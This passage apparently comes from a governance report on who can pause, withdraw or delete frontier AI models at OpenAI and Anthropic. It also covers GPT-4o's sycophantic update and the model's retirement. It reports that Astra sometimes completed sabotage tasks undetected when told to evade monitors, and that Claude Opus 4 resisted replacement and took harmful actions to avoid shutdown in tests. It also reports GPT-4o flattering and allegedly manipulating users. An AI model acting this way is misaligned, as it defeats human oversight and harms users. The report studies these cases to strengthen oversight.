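The case for reading the approval right broadly rests on the committee's general task of overseeing safety processes "with respect to model development and deployment", since development ordinarily includes training. If the right covers everything in that task, the committee could refuse to let a suspended training run resume, or stop staff from using an unreleased model.

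However, the only stop that the agreements name is a halt to a release, and the 2024 announcement likewise referred to delaying launches. The phrase "up to and including" also suggests that halting a release is the most severe measure the committee can take, and ending a training run could be more severe. The nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority, and the contract that creates its approval right might settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither. Under the public texts, the committee can clearly review training and internal use, but its power to stop them is only arguable.

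The events of the summer give little support to the broad reading. OpenAI's announcements of 20 July, 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the committee. But in its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. The company also planned to discuss the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The directors may have approved the pauses privately, but the public cannot tell whether they ordered them, agreed to them or heard about them later.

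OpenAI's models had fewer safeguards inside the company than outside it, so it matters whether the committee can act well before release. OpenAI believes that the protections on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it had reduced them for the tests to measure what the models could do. A committee that acts only just before release would examine a model after this more dangerous stage.

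OpenAI has since added an earlier point at which someone could intervene. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, describes an evaluation that can block a model's internal use. The evaluation tests the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The overview presents this as a company process and gives the committee no role in it. If staff needed the committee's consent to override a failed evaluation, the committee's power would extend to internal use without directors having to supervise every experiment.

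The directors would still need to hear about problems in time. In the Hugging Face case, one team saw a warning in May, but it did not reach the managers dealing with the July outage in a form they understood. Directors who rely on those managers for briefings were even less likely to learn of it. Kolter's right to attend the corporation's board meetings would have helped only if somebody had raised the matter there.

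### The Not For Private Gain assessment

In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's conduct against each of the commitments the company had made to the attorneys general. The coalition rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, largely because of Kolter's testimony. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on three other commitments: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, the duty to give the nonprofit staff and resources, and the promise of a majority of independent directors.

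The charge about resources most directly concerns the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anybody to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The California memorandum requires the corporation to supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what that includes, the nonprofit's board decides. The directors could therefore have insisted on staff for the committee, and if they never did, they would be at least partly responsible for any shortage.

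The evidence that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule is weaker. The coalition argues that, given the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, the company could have foreseen and avoided it. But a manager who restarts a test too soon may have misjudged the danger without considering shareholders at all. Minutes or messages from the time could show whether shareholders' interests influenced the decision, but the public has not seen them.

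The coalition says six of the ten foundation directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They include D'Angelo, whose company's platform is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that buy OpenAI's services. The agreements let the corporation's board judge whether such ties compromise a director's independence, so OpenAI may be within the rules even if the coalition is right about the risk. By early September, OpenAI had also not named the second director who must serve only on the nonprofit's board. The deadline is in late October.

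Not For Private Gain also questioned whether the Preparedness Framework still binds the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. The new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development at the critical level, and applies mainly to models released outside the company. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate the framework they publish under its law, so OpenAI faces a legal penalty only for breaking the new framework's weaker commitments.

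The coalition thought that OpenAI had improvised Astra's safeguards, because the Preparedness Framework did not yet describe any for a critical model. OpenAI partly conceded this on 18 August, when it said that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and promised to revise it. But it had published a list of stricter controls on the day it announced that Astra might be critical, and it paused the work that did not meet them. This comes close to what the framework requires, though OpenAI wrote the controls only after it knew which model they would apply to.

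### When software stops first

OpenAI's new safeguards are also meant to allow faster stops, with protections that operate "at the speed of the AI agents themselves". For internal training and testing, detectors inspect a model's activity as it generates each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the likely violation is serious, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

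Software now makes some of these decisions without waiting for staff. Astra's public version runs with classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and "automatically stop potentially unauthorized activity", according to *Path to Astra*. They normally stop only a single task, and the model remains available to everyone else. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but for API customers the task ends.

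No committee of part-time directors could act this fast. But people still have to make several decisions about the software, including how suspicious an action must be before it triggers a stop. If the threshold is too low, the monitor will interrupt legitimate work, as OpenAI expects it sometimes will, and if it is too high, the monitor will miss dangerous actions. The company's staff deal with the interruptions every day, so they will be under pressure to loosen the settings. The committee could require its approval for any such change. It could also decide whether a user who wants a task finished should be the one to restart it.

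The directors would also need independent evidence that the monitors work, since Anthropic's own monitor missed many simulated attacks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of model reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. The monitors now cover far more of the company's work, but the *Safety overview* reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

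An automatic stop may also end only one task while the company goes on training the model, using it internally and preparing it for release. Somebody has to decide when repeated stops justify pausing the model, returning to an earlier version or abandoning the release. The committee has clear authority over the release. To decide on a pause or a return to an earlier version, it would need OpenAI to confirm that its approval right covers training and internal use, and to send it the monitors' records directly.

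## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose most of its directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no direct power to pause, withdraw or delete a model. They have to work through directors, whom they can appoint, advise and in most cases remove. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release on its own authority.

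Roberto Tallarita wanted companies with a social purpose to limit both their investors and their executives. The trust limits Anthropic's investors quite well but the founders much less, particularly on the terms Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

### The original design

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the company's outside lawyers, explains the design they helped to draft. Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful while laws and norms still did little to constrain the companies building it. They also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose was the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But without a further safeguard, ordinary shareholders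 would have elected all the directors responsible for upholding that purpose.

The lawyers devised a special class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone. Anthropic created it at the close of its Series C funding round, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The shares have almost no financial value but carry the right to elect directors. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, and each increase took effect after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. The trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when it announced a new member, so they lose no money if it holds back a profitable model.

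Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so the trustees can drop a colleague who does the job badly, but a trustee who keeps raising an unwelcome concern also needs the others' support to stay.

A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, such as those that would expose confidential customer information or take clearly unreasonable expense or effort. The confidentiality exception could matter in an emergency because evidence that a model is causing harm may be in customers' records.

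The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither would cover an ordinary product launch.

The trustees and the shareholders can change the arrangement together. Until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also change it together. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' own actions. The required supermajority grows over time, but they give no percentages.

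If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers mention no role for a public official, whereas the attorneys general of two states back OpenAI's commitments.

### Trustees and directors in 2026

As of late October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that proposed an "operating license" for AI chips. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October.

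Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, held the empty seat until August, when he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Nothing in the public record suggests that he was lenient toward Anthropic as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a financial interest in pleasing it, even without owning shares. A compulsory waiting period between the two posts would reduce this conflict of interest.

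The trust's appointees held a majority on Anthropic's board only briefly. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, cites Anthropic's announcement of 14 April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops.

That left six directors. The trust had appointed Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, apparently, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate of incorporation, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. So while the seat stays empty, Dario Amodei can defeat a pause that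 all three trust appointees support if the other two directors side with him.

### What the share offering changes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. The trust's Class T share carries no vote on other shareholder matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from these terms that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and can act only by changing who sits on the board.

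The offering also gives the seven co-founders a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company, but the trust's share never expires, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The trust is therefore likely to have more influence after most of the founders leave.

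Until then, the trust's majority depends on a board seat it does not fully control. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a condensed version of a CTV News story, reports that the trust elects three directors outright and that other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove one without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

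Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq, where Anthropic plans to list its shares, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls a majority of the board seats. This exemption legally allows Amodei, an executive, to help block the trust's choice of a seventh director.

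In a dispute over a pause, the trustees could replace only three of the seven directors on their own. The seventh director might agree with them, but they could not force agreement by threatening removal. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Under the terms in the prospectus, it seems able to do so only when enough directors cooperate or when the decision concerns the trust's own share. For example, under the certificate that loops examined, nobody could convert that share into an ordinary one without the trustees' consent.

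### From a trustee's concern to a stopped model

A trustee who believes that a model already in use is dangerous must first persuade the other trustees, who must persuade the directors, who must then instruct the company's managers. The times below are rough estimates, based where possible on comparable events.

| Step | Estimated time | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees obtain and assess the evidence | Days to weeks | They depend on Anthropic's staff for it, and the company may dispute a request |
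| Trustees agree to act and approach the directors | Hours to days | Four or five part-time trustees have to confer |
| Directors vote for a pause | A day in an emergency, weeks if they wait for a scheduled meeting | OpenAI's directors signed Sam Altman's dismissal on a Thursday and announced it on the Friday |
| If the directors refuse, trustees replace them | Days with candidates ready, otherwise months | Kreps's seat stayed empty for about five months |
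| Managers carry out the order | Hours for public access, longer for training and internal use | Anthropic withdrew two models after the US government's ninety-minute order of June 2026 |

The process might take between two days and a few weeks if the board is willing, mostly to establish the facts, but it could take months if the board is not. The trustees could shorten the process by choosing possible replacement directors in advance and agreeing with the board on what evidence would justify an emergency meeting. The Standard reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, currently Narasimhan and Liddell, which would be an obvious place to take an urgent concern.

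These estimates also assume that the chief executive obeys the board. If he refused, the directors would have to dismiss him, and they might face the same revolt by staff and investors that defeated OpenAI's board. Dismissing him would be harder than it was at OpenAI in one respect, because the founders could keep their own allies on the board throughout the dispute.

Advice is much quicker, since a trustee could telephone Dario Amodei within minutes. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it said the trust's work included advising the board and the company's leaders on AI's risks. Because the trustees can remove some directors, their advice carries more weight than an ordinary outside adviser's. Even so, they would be too slow to stop an escaped agent, as would OpenAI's part-time directors.

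### What the Responsible Scaling Policy promises

Anthropic's main rules on pausing are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Under the unusually specific October 2024 version, if a model crossed a capability threshold and Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place, even temporary ones, it would replace the model with a less capable one. It could bring the model back once it met the required standard. If Anthropic could not keep the weights secure, it would delete them, which is hard to reconcile with its later pledge to preserve the weights of models it retires.

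That version let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, decide whether a model had adequate safeguards. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust. The trustees could object to either kind of decision but could not block it.

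Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It relies on Risk Reports and on published plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Perez reads the current policy as not covering models already running.

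The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies end up with the most capable models. This is a serious argument against pausing training, but a weaker one for keeping a dangerous model in service, because withdrawing it removes at least one source of harm whatever competitors do. The exception also applies when competition is close, which is when a company has most to lose commercially from a pause and its managers are most likely to find reasons against one.

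Version 3.0 took effect seven weeks before the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board, so they could not have blocked it alone. A later board could presumably restore the earlier pledge, since the policy is voluntary. The trustees could ask board candidates about this before appointing them.

### The August pauses and outside evaluators

Anthropic stopped some of its own work in the summer of 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability. For several weeks it had also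 paused the higher-risk environments in which its models practised tasks during reinforcement learning.

Both measures applied to testing and training, so neither required Anthropic to withdraw a product from customers. Managers can also make this kind of operational decision alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the trust does not manage the company's daily operations. None of the trust's known rights would require Anthropic to get its consent before starting or ending such a pause. The trustees could have asked to see the evidence before work resumed, and the trust's appointees could have asked the board to approve the restart.

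The breaches also show the limits of a right to request information. Anthropic disclosed them more than three months after the earliest faulty evaluation. A trustee who did not know that the tests were reaching real organisations would have had no reason to ask.

Outside evaluators could help with this. In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, ANI reported that month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

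Evaluators inside the company could notice a failed test or a risky training run before managers had decided how to describe it. If evaluators can speak directly to the trustees and directors, the trust gains a source of information that management does not control. Otherwise, the trustees will still hear about problems through managers, who may want to play them down. The trustees could try to avoid this by using their existing right to request information to ask for every report the evaluators write.

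### What a stop would cost Anthropic

Anthropic could afford a short halt in sales. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to figures that thezvi collected. At that rate, halting all sales would cost roughly $180 million a day in revenue. Pausing one model would cost less, since many customers could switch to another version of Claude.

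A long stop would be much harder. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, and it owes much of that money even if it doesn't use the computers. A pause in training would also disrupt its plans. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to fall behind its rivals unless its AI can speed up its own development.

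The trustees own no shares, but the directors would have to defend these losses to shareholders. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly, according to Head Topics.

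### Whether the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known criticism, appeared long before the share offering. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because they could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. The lawyers who designed the trust reply that trustees who choose their own successors also need a check. Without the shareholders' override, nobody could correct trustees who used their power badly. A supermajority is also harder to assemble than a simple majority, and the rising threshold makes it harder still.

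The offering changes who is likely to use the override. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees will receive Class E shares largely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and these shares carry votes on certain limited matters. The threat to the trust therefore seems to have shifted from outside investors toward the company's own leaders and staff. A similar alliance of executives and employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 without the formal right to overrule it that such an alliance would have at Anthropic.

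Critics also object that important terms remain secret. When loops wrote in early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The certificate of incorporation contained no shareholder override, so the rules for one were presumably in the trust agreement. The prospectus has since disclosed a good deal about the share classes. Private companies often keep shareholder agreements confidential, but secrecy is harder to justify for a body that exists partly to protect the public, since outsiders cannot judge how easily somebody could abolish it.

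The trust's most important limitation for stopping a model is that it has no direct veto. There is a reasonable case for not giving it one, because directors have more contact with the company's staff and a legal duty to weigh all the interests at stake, whereas part-time trustees might stop a useful model on weak evidence. Owners also normally control a company by choosing its board. thezvi considers the trust a body for good governance and not for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds fit that description. None of the four is known mainly for AI safety research, so they may be better at judging whether a director is honest and independent than whether a model is safe.

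A limited emergency power would answer much of this objection. Anthropic could let the trustees pause a single model for perhaps 72 hours. The model would then resume unless the directors voted to extend the pause, so a mistaken pause would end by itself. The trustees would need to prove only that the evidence deserved an urgent decision, not that the model was dangerous. The directors would still decide what happened next, but managers could not keep the model running while the trustees tried to get the board to meet.

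## GPT-4o: an update reversed and a model retired

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model for most ChatGPT users for more than a year. In April 2025 the company replaced a faulty version of the model with an earlier one. In August it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but restored it for paying users within days, and in February 2026 it began to retire the model from ChatGPT permanently. OpenAI made these decisions itself and mentioned no order from its directors or a regulator in its announcements.

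Reversing the update and retiring the model were both technically simple. The hard parts were noticing that the updated version behaved badly and taking away a product that people had come to depend on.

### The April 2025 update

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and pleasing to users. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and several other changes each looked useful alone, but together they seem to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

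OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly gave good results. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of ChatGPT users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who try each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

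The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and the update had made those answers more likeable. A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had a written standard but no test that would block the launch of a model that broke it.

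### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. After watching how people used it over the weekend, OpenAI concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of bad behaviour could affect many people.

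The reset disrupted users very little because ChatGPT stayed online and OpenAI still had the earlier version. An oversight body that finds a similar fault could ask for the same two steps: a partial fix within hours and a full replacement within a day or so.

OpenAI then changed its rules for approving a launch. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company used tests for problems such as hallucination (making up facts) and deception mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat those problems, along with unreliability and bad personality traits, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would announce small updates and their known limitations.

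These rules would have strengthened the April testers' case, but might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI did not say how serious testers' doubts must be to block a launch, or who decides when managers disagree with them. The directors might not have helped either, because OpenAI had promised to brief the Safety and Security Committee on major releases and had thought this update too subtle to announce. Directors who review only major releases can easily miss a harmful change to a model they approved a year earlier.

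### Withdrawn and restored in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in the new model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu of models, but many had deliberately chosen the one they used.

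Some users complained that the change had broken their working routines, and others that they had lost a companion. The next day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. By 12 August every paying user had it back, and he said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model again. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on for work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o so quickly because it had never stopped running the model for developers.

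In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some emotional or sensitive conversations to another model, even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The measure was much narrower than withdrawing GPT-4o, because OpenAI replaced the model only where it saw more risk and left it available for ordinary tasks. Users objected mainly that OpenAI had switched models without telling them.

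### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that its newer models offered warmer styles of conversation and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fifteen days probably did not amount to "plenty of notice". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.

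The number of people affected is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) estimated 800,000, based on 800 million users. The petition *Save GPT-4o* argued that the percentage behind these estimates was misleading, because free users could not select the model and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. That is a fair objection to using the percentage as a measure of demand, but it does not undermine OpenAI's simpler point that nearly everyone was using another model by then.

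GPT-4o stayed available longer through OpenAI's API than in ChatGPT. The version tuned for chat, which many of its admirers preferred, was due to leave the API on 16 February 2026, according to VentureBeat. The oldest general version was due to follow on 23 October. OpenAI has scheduled the last two versions to shut down on 14 January 2027, with three months' notice. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal, and the schedule gives no such reason. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated computers to keep a model running after its shutdown date. A regulator that orders a company to retire "GPT-4o" would therefore have to specify which versions to retire and which customers must lose them.

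### How attachment raises the cost

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied nearly 1,500 posts on X from the days around the August withdrawal. Over a third of the posts treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Clubic adds that posts describing the change as forced were twice as likely to include claims about rights, consent or autonomy. People who post during a protest are not typical users, so these shares are weak evidence of how common such attachment is. But they help explain why the offer of a more capable model did not satisfy the protesters.

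Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing the support they relied on. She also thought the model could help people who are isolated or neurodivergent, for example by letting them practise social skills.

The same warmth may have done serious harm. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, 量子位 reported. Some cases concern people who had discussed suicide plans with it at length. If these allegations are even partly right, the people most in danger from the model may also be among those a sudden withdrawal would hurt most.

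Platformer argued that AI companies should give users at least several months to change models, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. This is sensible for a model that is merely old. But the exception would not cover a model that may be encouraging suicidal users, because that danger falls well short of a catastrophe, so users would be exposed to it for several more months. An oversight body could instead act in stages, first closing the model to new users and sending the riskiest conversations elsewhere, openly this time, and then giving existing users a fixed date and help with the change.

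Users' attachment to a model also puts pressure on whoever decides whether to retire it. In August 2025 OpenAI gave in to that pressure within a day. In February 2026 it went ahead with the retirement despite the protests. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* described a petition to keep the model with more than 20,000 signatures and users threatening to cancel their subscriptions. By then OpenAI had a closer substitute and had given some warning. The protest seems to have postponed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months.

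An overseer should treat such a protest as weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that flatters people will win defenders through the same trait that makes it risky, just as the April update won over the users in its trial. The protest is much better evidence of what users will lose when the model is withdrawn, and the overseer should plan for that loss.

### What Anthropic keeps

Since February, some of GPT-4o's supporters have asked for its weights as well as its return. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October, according to 量子位. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company plans to archive GPT-4o or eventually destroy it.

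Anthropic has made the promise that the coalition wanted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published that November, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use, records any preferences it expresses about future models, and stores the transcript with the weights. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences.

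Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The company also thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when it had no ethical way to do so, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to resist retirement if it is less final. This is plausible, but the announcement includes no experiment comparing how models behave with and without the promise.

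The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic says the setting can bias the answers. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic responded with a standard interview procedure and a support page, which would both be useful even if the model had no preferences.

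Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request, rather than only archiving it. It also began publishing weekly essays by the model, which staff review but do not edit, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder called this an exception to the company's normal practice, and Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. It retired seven more between February and the end of November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists these retirements, the company gives at least 60 days' notice and hopes one day to make past models publicly available again.

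Cost explains much of the difference between Opus 3 and the other models. Anthropic says the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number, but describes storing weights as a small, low-cost step. Its promise to store them is voluntary, unlike the duty in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, and no outside body enforces it.

### Orders to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to do the opposite and delete models. In 2021 it settled a case alleging that Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had misled users about its facial recognition feature and kept their photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this. It had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary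 Algorithm*. The reasoning, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains, is that a model is partly a product of its training data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained by breaking the law.

The FTC used the remedy again in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2023 it reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Of these cases, Rite Aid's is the closest to a failed deployment, because the system had harmed people while in use. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models developed from them. The FTC also banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because deletion alone would not have stopped the company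 from buying another system.

After Everalbum, the lawyers Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues expected regulators to be willing to scrap models (*Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*). The FTC has since become more cautious. Law360 reported that in 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. In June the FTC ordered an education company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students, but *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) mentions no order about models. The titles in the FTC's list of recent privacy actions don't mention one either, although a title may leave out some of an order's terms. There is thus no clear example of a new model-deletion order from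 2025 or 2026.

These orders establish that a US agency can make a company destroy a model, but they do not give it a general power over dangerous models. The FTC acted because companies had misused data or had deceived or harmed consumers, and it obtained most of the deletions through settlements. The developer of a frontier model worth billions of dollars would have far more reason to fight such an order in court than the maker of a photo app.

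### Whether to keep or delete

An overseer that has ended a model's original use has roughly four options.

| Option | Example | Can the old use resume? | Who could misuse the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Claude Opus 3 | Yes, quickly | Its remaining users, the company or a thief |
| Sealed archive | Anthropic's other retired models | Yes, after some technical work | The company or a thief |
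| Publishing the weights | What some supporters of GPT-4o want | Yes, and nobody can stop it again | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Deletion | Everalbum's models | Only by training a new model | Nobody, if every copy is gone |

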